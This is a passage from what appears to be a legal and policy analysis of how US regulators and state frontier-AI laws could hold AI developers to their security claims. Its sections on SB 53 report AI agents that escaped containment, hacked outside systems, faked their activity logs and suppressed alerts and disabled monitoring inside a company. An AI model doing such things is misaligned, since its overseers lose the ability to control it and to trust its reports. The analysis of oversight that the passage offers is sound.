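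The FTC's power over data security rests largely on its case against the hotel group Wyndham. Hackers broke into Wyndham's network three times in 2008 and 2009 and took payment details for more than 619,000 customers. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had stored card numbers in readable text and used easily guessed passwords, despite promising standard safeguards in its privacy policy. Wyndham argued that Congress had never given the agency power over cybersecurity, and that the agency had never told companies what it expected. A federal appeals court rejected both arguments in 2015. It held that Wyndham needed only fair notice that its conduct could break the statute, and thought Wyndham should have recognised that possibility after the second break-in. A developer whose agents had already escaped once would also struggle to claim that it lacked notice.

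The FTC lost a later case because its order was too vague. An employee of LabMD, a medical testing company, had installed a file-sharing program that exposed the details of 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. In 2018 another appeals court struck the order down because it didn't require LabMD to do or stop doing anything specific, so no judge could have decided whether the company had obeyed. The FTC has since written specific measures into its orders. For an AI developer, these could include two-person approval and a log of every access to the weights. An order that only required RAND's security level 3 would be easier to challenge in court.

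*AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) made it much harder for the FTC to recover money for consumers. For decades the agency had gone straight to court and won repayments under a section of the Act that mentions only injunctions. A trial court had ordered a payday lender to pay $1.27 billion under that section, but the Supreme Court held unanimously that it doesn't authorise such payments. To recover money, the FTC must now usually win an order in its own administrative proceeding, then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. It also usually can't seek a civil penalty for a first violation of section 5. In 2020 it accused the video-call company Zoom of falsely advertising end-to-end encryption, and Zoom accepted a 20-year order but paid nothing.

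If a company breaks such an order, the FTC can seek up to $53,088 per violation, at the rate set in 2025. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 over breaches of an earlier order.

The FTC would have a reasonable deception case against the developer in the example, because the two-person claim is precise and false. The developer's best reply would be that people don't choose a chatbot based on who can copy its weights. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, but a court might doubt that a sentence read only by policy specialists is material. The case would be stronger if the developer had put the claim in its sales material, or if the same weakness exposed customers' conversations. Unfairness is harder to prove, since consumers would be harmed only if someone stole the weights and then used the model against them.

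### The FTC's current stance on AI

In July 2026 the FTC published its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It mainly targets developers that steer a model's answers against consumers' reasonable expectations, even to comply with a state law such as Colorado's. An executive order had directed the agency to address this, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026); the agency's earlier AI work mostly concerned false claims about what products could do.

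The draft also confirms that AI products have no exemption from section 5. Sayyed (2026), commenting on the draft, calls this settled law and cites recent FTC cases over claims about AI performance. These include cases against Evolv, which sells AI-based weapons scanners, and DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer". A claim about who can open a file of model weights is at least as easy to check as a claim about how well a scanner works.

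The FTC has since begun to look at safety incidents directly. On 30 September it disclosed an industry-wide investigation that covers Anthropic, OpenAI and the evaluator METR, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). Two weeks later it subpoenaed the two developers for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Infobae adds that each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and covered marketing materials, which suggests that the FTC is comparing what the companies told customers with what they did. The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, but had taken no formal action against either company by 4 November.

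Infobae reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said logs from the incidents show systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. If a court accepted that, a developer could hardly blame its model. Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models' design.

### The SEC and SolarWinds

The SEC's main anti-fraud rule prohibits false or misleading statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. The agency must prove that whoever made the statement knew it was false or was reckless about it. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Unlike a private investor, the SEC doesn't have to show that anyone relied on the statement or lost money. It can seek injunctions, civil penalties, the surrender of profits, and bans on individuals serving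 as directors or officers.

The SEC's most important case about a published security statement began with an attack by Russian state hackers on SolarWinds, which makes network-management software. The hackers hid malicious code in updates to the company's Orion product, and the company disclosed the attack in December 2020. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown. SolarWinds had claimed in a Security Statement on its website that it required strong passwords and limited employees' access to what their jobs needed. The SEC contrasted these claims with internal documents that described serious weaknesses in both areas.

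A federal judge in New York dismissed most of the case in July 2024 but let the claim about the Security Statement go ahead. According to Mondaq's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO*, the judge found that the SEC had plausibly alleged that the statement was materially false about access controls and passwords, and that Brown had the necessary state of mind. He dismissed the claims over the company's other statements before the attack because he found those statements to be puffery, meaning praise too vague for anyone to rely on. He also rejected the SEC's theory that its rules on internal accounting controls covered cybersecurity.

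This ruling fits the example closely. SolarWinds wrote its statement for customers, as the developer might write for policymakers, but investors could read it too. The developer's claim is also about access controls, and its managers knew it was false. A vague promise of "industry-leading security" would probably have counted as puffery.

The case never reached trial. The two sides told the court in July 2025 that they had agreed a settlement in principle, but on 20 November the SEC dropped its remaining claims "with prejudice", so it can't bring them again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) attributes the decision only to "the exercise of its discretion". McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) points out that the court papers don't explain what had changed since July either.

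Outsiders can therefore only infer the reasons for the decision, which *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues, 2025) calls a U-turn. SolarWinds had argued that a technical statement for customers, first published before the company's shares were listed, didn't matter to investors. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds* notes that the SEC dropped the case soon after both sides filed their arguments on the surviving claims. Security officers had also complained that the case would "weaponize" honest internal risk assessments, according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*. The SEC's leadership had also changed since it sued.

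The change of leadership at the SEC may matter most, because it is reversible. The dismissal left the 2024 ruling in place, and other judges can follow it but don't have to. The SEC generally has five years to seek penalties, so new leadership could sue over a false statement a developer makes in 2026.

### What changes when AI developers sell shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after it raised more than $107 billion in a public offering and private placements, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, had listed in June. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially that month. OpenAI doesn't plan to list until 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading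 after biggest IPO*. Google and Meta have been public companies for years.

The anti-fraud rule already applied when these companies raised money privately. A public offering adds a registration statement, and people who buy the shares can sue over a false statement of material fact in it without proving that the company knew it was false. A listed company must also keep reporting, and SEC rules adopted in 2023 require it to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. It also has many more shareholders who might sue. SolarWinds paid nothing to the SEC, but it had already agreed to pay its shareholders $26 million.

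In its registration statement, Anthropic warns that hackers, including states, could gain access to its models and other proprietary data. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also warns that people might get jobs there under false identities, or that outsiders might pressure its employees. Anthropic also warns that models which help build their successors could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate". Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes its warning that such research could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". SpaceX's own filing lists California's and New York's frontier AI laws among the rules that could expose it to penalties or halt its products.

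Warnings like these protect a company, because investors who have read that spies may steal the weights can't easily claim they weren't told. But a company can mislead investors by describing something as a risk when it has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent, Alphabet, for telling them that its risks hadn't materially changed after it had discovered a flaw exposing users' data. Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million. Anthropic has avoided this mistake over containment. NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* reports that the company disclosed in the filing that four of its models had hacked into other organisations' systems. In one case a model gained administrator access and read a person's private information.

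General warnings wouldn't protect the developer in the example, since its two-person claim is about the present. Real developers publish similar material. One of Anthropic's risk reports has an appendix on the security of its model weights that lists notable controls. A developer that lists a control it doesn't have is in much the same position as SolarWinds.

Whether investors would care about a security failure is easier to judge here than it was for SolarWinds. On thezvi's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the filing makes AI that improves AI the core of Anthropic's business plan, and Anthropic loses to its rivals if it fails to build it. Theft of that system could destroy much of what shareholders are paying for. But importance under securities law depends on financial effect. If the most likely thief is a foreign intelligence service that would never compete for Anthropic's customers,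 the theft could be a disaster for the public but only a modest loss for shareholders.

### The Justice Department and false claims for payment

The False Claims Act lets the government sue a supplier that knowingly makes a false claim for payment or uses a false statement to get paid. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. The falsehood must also have mattered to the decision to pay. The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty of $14,308 to $28,619 for each false claim at 2025 rates.

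Private citizens can bring these suits on the government's behalf. A successful whistleblower usually gets 15 to 25 per cent of the money recovered if the Justice Department takes over the case, and 25 to 30 per cent if it doesn't. According to Mayer Brown's *False Claims Act Enforcement* (2026), whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 suits in the 2025 fiscal year, and settlements and judgments of all kinds exceeded $6.8 billion. Cybersecurity cases account for a small part of that money. The department recovered more than $50 million from them in 2025, according to the National Law Review.

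Mintz's *Cybersecurity-Related Enforcement Under the False Claims Act in 2025* (2026) describes settlements with defence contractors, research institutions and health care companies. These are seven from 2025 and 2026:

| Supplier | Settlement | What the government alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Health Net Federal Services and Centene | $11.25 million, February 2025 | Health Net falsely certified that it met the security terms of a contract to run health benefits for military families. |
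| MORSECORP | $4.6 million, March 2025 | It left an inflated security score on file with the Defense Department. |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | $8.4 million, May 2025 | Raytheon did defence work on an internal system that lacked required safeguards. |
| Illumina | $9.8 million, July 2025 | It sold agencies gene-sequencing machines with insecure software and misstated the standards the software met. |
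| Aero Turbine and Gallant Capital | $1.75 million, July 2025 | They failed to control access to sensitive Air Force information. |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | $875,000, September 2025 | A laboratory lacked antivirus software, and the Defense Department received a false security score. |
| LOGZONE | $507,144, June 2026 | It knowingly failed to meet the security requirements of Navy contracts. |

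The Health Net figure comes from whistleblower.law's *$11.25 Million FCA Settlement Underscores Cybersecurity Compliance is a DOJ Priority*, and the LOGZONE figure comes from the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*.

The MORSECORP case is the closest parallel to an AI developer rating its own security. The company had given itself 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. Its consultant later put the score at −142, but the company left the old figure in place for almost a year, until after it received a subpoena. Lawyers expect more such cases, and Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor* (2026) treats the LOGZONE settlement as a sign of closer scrutiny of contractors' self-assessments.

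The law firm Hogan Lovells says the department bases these cases on the contract, so a supplier can be liable for missing safeguards even if nobody has broken in. The firm notes that the department rarely takes cyber-fraud claims to court. The suppliers settled, so judges have tested the approach less than the number of cases might suggest.

### When selling a model to the government creates liability

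A developer that sells a model to an agency can have security weaknesses without making a false claim. Federal contracts commonly require suppliers to protect the government's own data, using a standard list of controls for sensitive defence information and a separate authorisation for cloud services. A developer could meet both requirements on the systems that serve the agency while protecting its model weights badly. A model that it uses only for its own research may be on a separate network that the contract doesn't cover.

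The developer in the example would face the greatest risk of liability if its contract repeated the two-person promise or required it to follow its published framework, because each invoice could then be a false claim. If the developer had made the promise to win the contract, the government could argue that the lie made every later claim for payment false. The government would have a weak case if the promise appeared only on the website and the contract concerned only the agency's data. An agency that wants this protection should therefore make the security of the weights a term of the contract.

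Officials can also weaken a case by continuing to pay after they learn of a problem. The Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that if the government pays a claim in full while knowing that the supplier has broken a requirement, the payment is strong evidence that the requirement didn't matter. An agency that learns about the 40 engineers and keeps paying may be unable to recover the money.

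Damages depend on the contract's price and how much value the government received. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Triple damages on a full $200 million would be $600 million, but only if the government had received nothing of value, and an agency with a working model has received most of what it paid for. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1. Triple damages on that price would be at most $3, so any substantial liability would come from the penalties for each claim.

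An engineer who knows that a developer does not follow its stated two-person rule may find even a modest case worth bringing. State AI laws protect some whistleblowers from retaliation, but the False Claims Act also pays them. The whistleblower in the MORSECORP case received $851,000.

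## Laws that make a developer's published framework binding

Consumer, securities and procurement laws mostly penalise developers for statements they chose to make, so a developer that publishes nothing about its security faces little risk of a penalty under these laws. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315 remove that option for the largest companies by requiring them to publish frontier AI frameworks. In California and New York, the attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework, but the developer still decides what to promise in it.

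California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, a year before signing SB 53. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. New York later amended its Act to copy most of SB 53's wording, and the amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Why supporters let developers choose the standard

Supporters of these laws point to uncertainty about where AI is heading. In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that rules written too early may lock in measures that don't work, but that waiting leaves society exposed. They propose trusting developers, who have much of the relevant expertise, to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check the claims. Lawmakers can then use that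 evidence to write better rules.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. For example, a 2024 law listing controls against human thieves would probably have included nothing about agents leaving each other notes in a software service, as they did at OpenAI.

Supporters also want to protect careful developers from careless rivals. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made voluntary safety commitments, and Wiener argued in a California State Senate press release that writing these into law would create a level playing field. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because it stops developers from quietly abandoning their commitments when models become more capable or competition gets fiercer. Anthropic also liked the law's flexibility and its exemptions for smaller companies.

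ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) accepts that California's law holds companies to their own commitments, but points out that it has no systematic way to check whether they comply. The state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi and colleagues, who support the law, also want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

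### Who has to comply

Under both laws, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A *large* frontier developer and its affiliates also had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Only large frontier developers have to publish a framework, and only they face the laws' main penalties. A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks SB 53, but the penalty clause doesn't apply to it. To penalise the developer, California would have to sue under another law, such as the Unfair Competition Law, which bans "unlawful" business practices.

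The revenue test can miss developers of systems that speed up AI research. A start-up could raise billions of dollars, train such a system and use it only to build the next one. With no revenue, it wouldn't need a framework, even if its weights were very attractive to thieves. A legislative proposal that Anthropic (2026) published in June would close this gap by also covering developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

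### What the framework must cover on security

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten topics that a framework must address, including "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. "Unreleased" probably means the public can't download the weights, in which case the bill also protects a model that customers can use only through an online service. The clause doesn't mention training methods or other research secrets, although a rival might find these as useful as the weights.

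SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of security. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, so a developer could arguably satisfy the clause on insiders by stating that it doesn't try to stop the most sophisticated ones. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, has slightly stricter wording and requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic. That would give New York a better argument against a framework that covers security in two vague sentences.

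Both laws also require the developer to comply with the framework it has written. The developer in the earlier example claims that two people must approve every access to its weights, but 40 engineers can each copy them alone. If the two-person rule is in its framework, California can seek a penalty without showing that the claim mattered to a consumer, an investor or a government buyer. If the framework promises only "appropriate access controls", the state would first have to persuade a court that letting 40 people copy the weights was inappropriate.

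A developer can also change its framework without official approval, though it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The developer in the example could therefore drop the two-person rule without tightening anything else, and publish its justification up to 30 days later. It would still be liable for breaches committed while the rule applied, and it would still have to describe its security. Supporters would add that customers, journalists and lawmakers would see the change.

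Making every commitment binding turns small lapses into violations too. In October 2024, Anthropic listed several failures to follow its own policy, including finishing a round of model evaluations three days late. A developer that missed a deadline like that in its SB 53 framework today would be breaking the law. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, so a court could keep it very small.

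### Models in internal use

Both laws apply before a model's release, when developers use it most heavily for research. The framework must explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments before using a model extensively inside the company, and how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the systems meant to oversee it.

Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of these internal risks, normally every three months. In California the summaries go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, but the office has no power under SB 53 to delay or stop a model's internal use. The public can't see the summaries. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, according to a California Legislature bill analysis, but late amendments made them confidential.

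### False statements and redactions

SB 53 bans any frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also bans large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban applies to statements outside the framework too, so it could cover a blog post or an interview.

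The ban has an exception for honest mistakes, which applies if the developer made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable given what was known. In the example, the security team had told senior managers about the 40 engineers, so the company would struggle to meet either condition. A developer that had commissioned a competent audit and didn't know about the problem would have a good defence.

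But that defence covers only the false statement. SB 53 has no good-faith exception for failing to follow the framework, so the honest developer could still owe a penalty for the weak access controls. An attorney general may therefore find it easier to prove that a developer failed to follow its framework than that it lied.

Developers may redact published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Some redaction is sensible because a complete account of how a company guards its weights would help a thief. A redacted commitment probably still binds the developer, because it remains part of the framework. But outsiders couldn't tell if the developer broke it, and the attorney general would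 need to obtain the full text.

### Reporting and penalties

Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident". California and New York define four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
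- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

Only the deception category can apply when nobody has suffered harm. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The ordinary deadlines are longer, and are among the main differences between the two states:

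| | California (SB 53) | New York (amended RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining that it happened, or learning enough to reasonably believe so |
| Schedule for internal-risk summaries | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the office accepts |
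| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Registration | None | A disclosure statement every two years, and a share of the office's costs |

New York's choice of the Department of Financial Services may matter as much as its shorter deadline, because the department has experience of examining companies' defences. It has enforced cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers since 2017.

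In both states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. California's legislature cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million in late amendments. Neither law specifies how to count violations, so a court would have to decide whether a control that was missing for a year counts as one violation or many.

SB 53's penalty clause doesn't mention injunctions, so California would need to use its general law to have a court order a developer to repair its security, as it is doing against OpenAI. SB 53 allows this because it states that its duties add to those in other laws and don't limit existing remedies. That statement also weakens OpenAI's possible argument that the legislature meant SB 53 to replace general law for this kind of incident.

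The state depends on insiders to report violations. SB 53 bans retaliation against employees who do, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The late amendments removed protections for contractors. An engineer outside the protected group who noticed the 40 colleagues' access would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

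### What Illinois added

Illinois passed state representative Daniel Didech's S.B. 315 in 2026. AEI groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois was the first state to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published frameworks in these laws and in bills in other states, including Michigan and Massachusetts.

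### Theft of weights that hurts nobody

Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of a system that speeds up AI research and runs the system in its own data centre to improve its own models. If nobody is killed or injured, neither law requires the developer to report the theft. If a weapon designed with one of the thief's later models kills people years afterwards, the developer may never learn of the connection.

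The definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover a spy copying a model's weights. It includes property losses of more than $1 billion, and the weights might well be worth that much, but the loss must arise from an incident in which a model helps to create a weapon, acts without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or evades control. If the model copied out its own weights, the state could argue that the model had evaded control, though the developer would reply that it had lost nothing because it still had its copy.

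Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that New York's original bill would have made the theft or "escape" of a model reportable before it caused any harm. New York dropped this requirement when it adopted California's definitions. Anthropic's June proposal would restore part of it by making any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights reportable within 15 days.

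The main argument for a high threshold is that officials could be overwhelmed by reports of minor security problems. That is a good reason not to require a report for every software flaw or suspicious login, but it hardly applies to completed thefts of frontier weights, which ought to be rare and which the government would want to know about quickly. Under the current laws, a publicly traded developer might have to tell its shareholders about a theft that it doesn't have to report to the state's emergency office.

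### Faster AI research is not a named risk

A framework must set out how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but the definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention the ability to speed up AI research. A developer can therefore argue that it needs no threshold for that ability and no extra security once a model has it.

A state could use the wording to argue otherwise. A risk counts as catastrophic if the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model would materially contribute to mass harm from an incident involving *a* frontier model. The text doesn't clearly require both to be the same model. If thieves could use a badly secured research system to build a successor that helps with biological weapons, the poor storage of the first model might count as a catastrophic risk. But the harm must also be foreseeable,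 and a developer would say that harm that depends on a model nobody has built yet is too speculative.

The practical effect may be limited for now, because models that are good at AI research tend to be good at hacking too, and a framework with a strict cybersecurity tier could require strong protection for the same weights. That tier might not provide strong protection if a developer trained a specialised research model with weak hacking skills, or if its framework required less security for cyber risks than for research automation, as Google's already does.

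Anthropic's June proposal would remove the doubt by naming automated research and development as a separate risk category. Anthropic's reason is that it could accelerate or amplify the other risks. Ziosi and colleagues regard SB 53 as a critical first step, but write that California will need to respond to the challenges of recursive self-improvement.

### Research thresholds in a separate document

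A developer that does set a threshold for AI research can put it in a document other than the one it files for compliance. Anthropic has two documents. It says that its *Frontier Compliance Framework* serves SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, while its *Responsible Scaling Policy* remains voluntary. The two differ in the risks they cover:

| | *Frontier Compliance Framework* | *Responsible Scaling Policy* |
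|---|---|---|
| Status, according to Anthropic | Meets legal requirements | Voluntary |
| Risks | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
| Protection of weights | Describes how Anthropic protects them | Recommends roughly RAND level 4 once the automated-research threshold is crossed |

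Anthropic's announcement of the compliance framework doesn't list automated research as a risk. The voluntary policy contains the threshold for automated research and the security that goes with it. In a footnote to that policy, Anthropic explains that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning rather than any statutory one, and deals with laws such as SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks".

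California could challenge this separation. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and the developer's label doesn't settle whether a document qualifies. The voluntary policy fits that definition fairly well. Anthropic would probably reply that the law requires "a" framework, that it has published one and that nothing forbids a company from aiming higher elsewhere. That reply seems stronger, because enforcing every voluntary document would penalise companies for going beyond the law.

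Although the voluntary policy is separate from the compliance framework, SB 53's ban on false statements could still apply if Anthropic made a false claim in the policy about how it manages a catastrophic risk, as the law defines that term. The compliance framework's protections for model weights also bind the company whatever research threshold a model has reached. But California would find it hard to enforce the increase in security that Anthropic considers necessary once AI can automate research. The voluntary policy only recommends that increase to the industry, so moving that recommendation into the compliance framework unchanged would achieve little.

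### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of how to read a binding framework came five weeks after SB 53 took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman described as the company's first to reach the "High" cybersecurity category in its *Preparedness Framework*. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release violated the framework and therefore SB 53.

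According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with high cyber risk, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy, based on proxy tests and the opinions of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way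 to measure long-range autonomy.

The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that OpenAI should have fixed any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said he had read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

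The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI safety, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. When Bonta sued OpenAI in November, he made no claim under SB 53.

If the dispute reached a court, the result would depend largely on which side unclear wording favours. SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, and judges often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. A company facing a penalty can usually argue that it lacked fair notice of the rule, but that argument is harder to make when the company wrote the rule itself. OpenAI would do better to argue that its reading was the natural one and that it had applied it consistently. If it had honestly and reasonably believed that it was complying, the good-faith exception would protect its public statements, but not a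 failure to put the safeguards in place.

The complaint concerned safeguards against a model's misbehaviour, not the security of its weights, but the same argument could arise over thresholds for AI research. Anthropic wrote in February that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed its research threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. When it rewrote its policy later that month, it said pre-set capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. An attorney general trying to show that a model had crossed such a threshold would be contesting a judgement that the developer finds hard to make.

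OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May, so anyone who accuses it of breaking the *Preparedness Framework* may also have to show that SB 53 still makes the older document binding.

### Why the Hugging Face intrusion was not reportable

In August, California's emergency office applied SB 53's definitions to a containment failure, the Hugging Face intrusion. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson later said the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

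The office was clearly right on most of the definitions. Nobody stole model weights, the loss of control injured no one and the damage was far below $1 billion. The deception category is less clear. Mission Local reports that, according to METR's investigation, the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. The attack took place during an evaluation, but the exception for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception that undermines the developer's controls. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking and didn't want the agents to hide anything from it.

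The state would still have to find that the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Agents breaking into a company's production systems without human direction would be some evidence of that, because the definition of catastrophic risk includes autonomous cyberattacks. Others could reasonably conclude that an attempt to cheat on a test was far from causing a billion-dollar disaster. SB 53 gives no guidance on how large an increase in risk is "material".

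OpenAI later admitted that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The evaluation exception would not protect OpenAI in that case. If the agents did so deceptively, the episode would come closer to meeting the definition than the Hugging Face attack. The public can't easily find out whether OpenAI reported it, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The emergency office will publish only anonymous, aggregated information, starting in 2027.

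Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told the hearing it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Wiener told Mission Local he believed SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have covered the incident. Newsom's office responded that SB 53 "was designed to be updated".

However, the law's updating process doesn't cover this problem. The Department of Technology must recommend changes each year to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not to those of a critical safety incident or a catastrophic risk. The legislature would have to reconsider those two on its own initiative. In New York, the new office's annual report must include any changes it recommends to the Act as a whole.

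### OpenAI's proposed amendments

Two weeks after the hearing, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In a LinkedIn post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also proposed requiring them to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around internal security controls.

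The monitoring rule would have applied to the Hugging Face test, which OpenAI ran without the chain-of-thought monitor that it used elsewhere. It would also depart from the idea behind SB 53, because the legislature would choose a safeguard instead of leaving the choice to each developer. OpenAI has an interest in the amendment because it has already adopted stricter monitoring rules of its own, and the amendment would impose similar burdens on its competitors.

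OpenAI's proposals, as Engadget quotes them, would require developers to watch for serious incidents but don't expressly require them to report what they find. A developer could detect and stop an attack like the one on Hugging Face and have no duty to tell the state. In November, Ziosi and colleagues were still calling on California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The proposals also cover only what models do. If a person stole the weights of a research system, the developer would have no duty to report it unless someone was hurt.

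## Standards set by law and checked by outsiders

A developer can obey SB 53 while promising almost nothing about security, and it can break a strict promise for years without California finding out. People who want the law to set a minimum standard object mainly to weak promises, while people who want outside auditors worry more about broken promises. Many want both measures, though one of the best-known advocates of outside checks thinks governments shouldn't write security standards yet.

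Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would let federal agencies set minimum standards, drawn partly from the industry's best practice, and would require independent checks. It objects that under SB 53 a large company could say, in effect, that it does nothing about catastrophic risks because it doesn't think they matter. ARI also wants the government to have emergency powers, because SB 53 doesn't oblige a company to reduce a catastrophic risk even after the company has found one.

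### Accounts that nobody audits

In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Dean Ball, a policy writer and former White House adviser on AI, argues that SB 53 and the RAISE Act have put AI developers in the position of public companies without auditors. If the law made Walmart publish its income but nobody audited the figure, investors would have little reason to believe it. When a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, no trusted body could settle what the framework meant, so people argued about it online.

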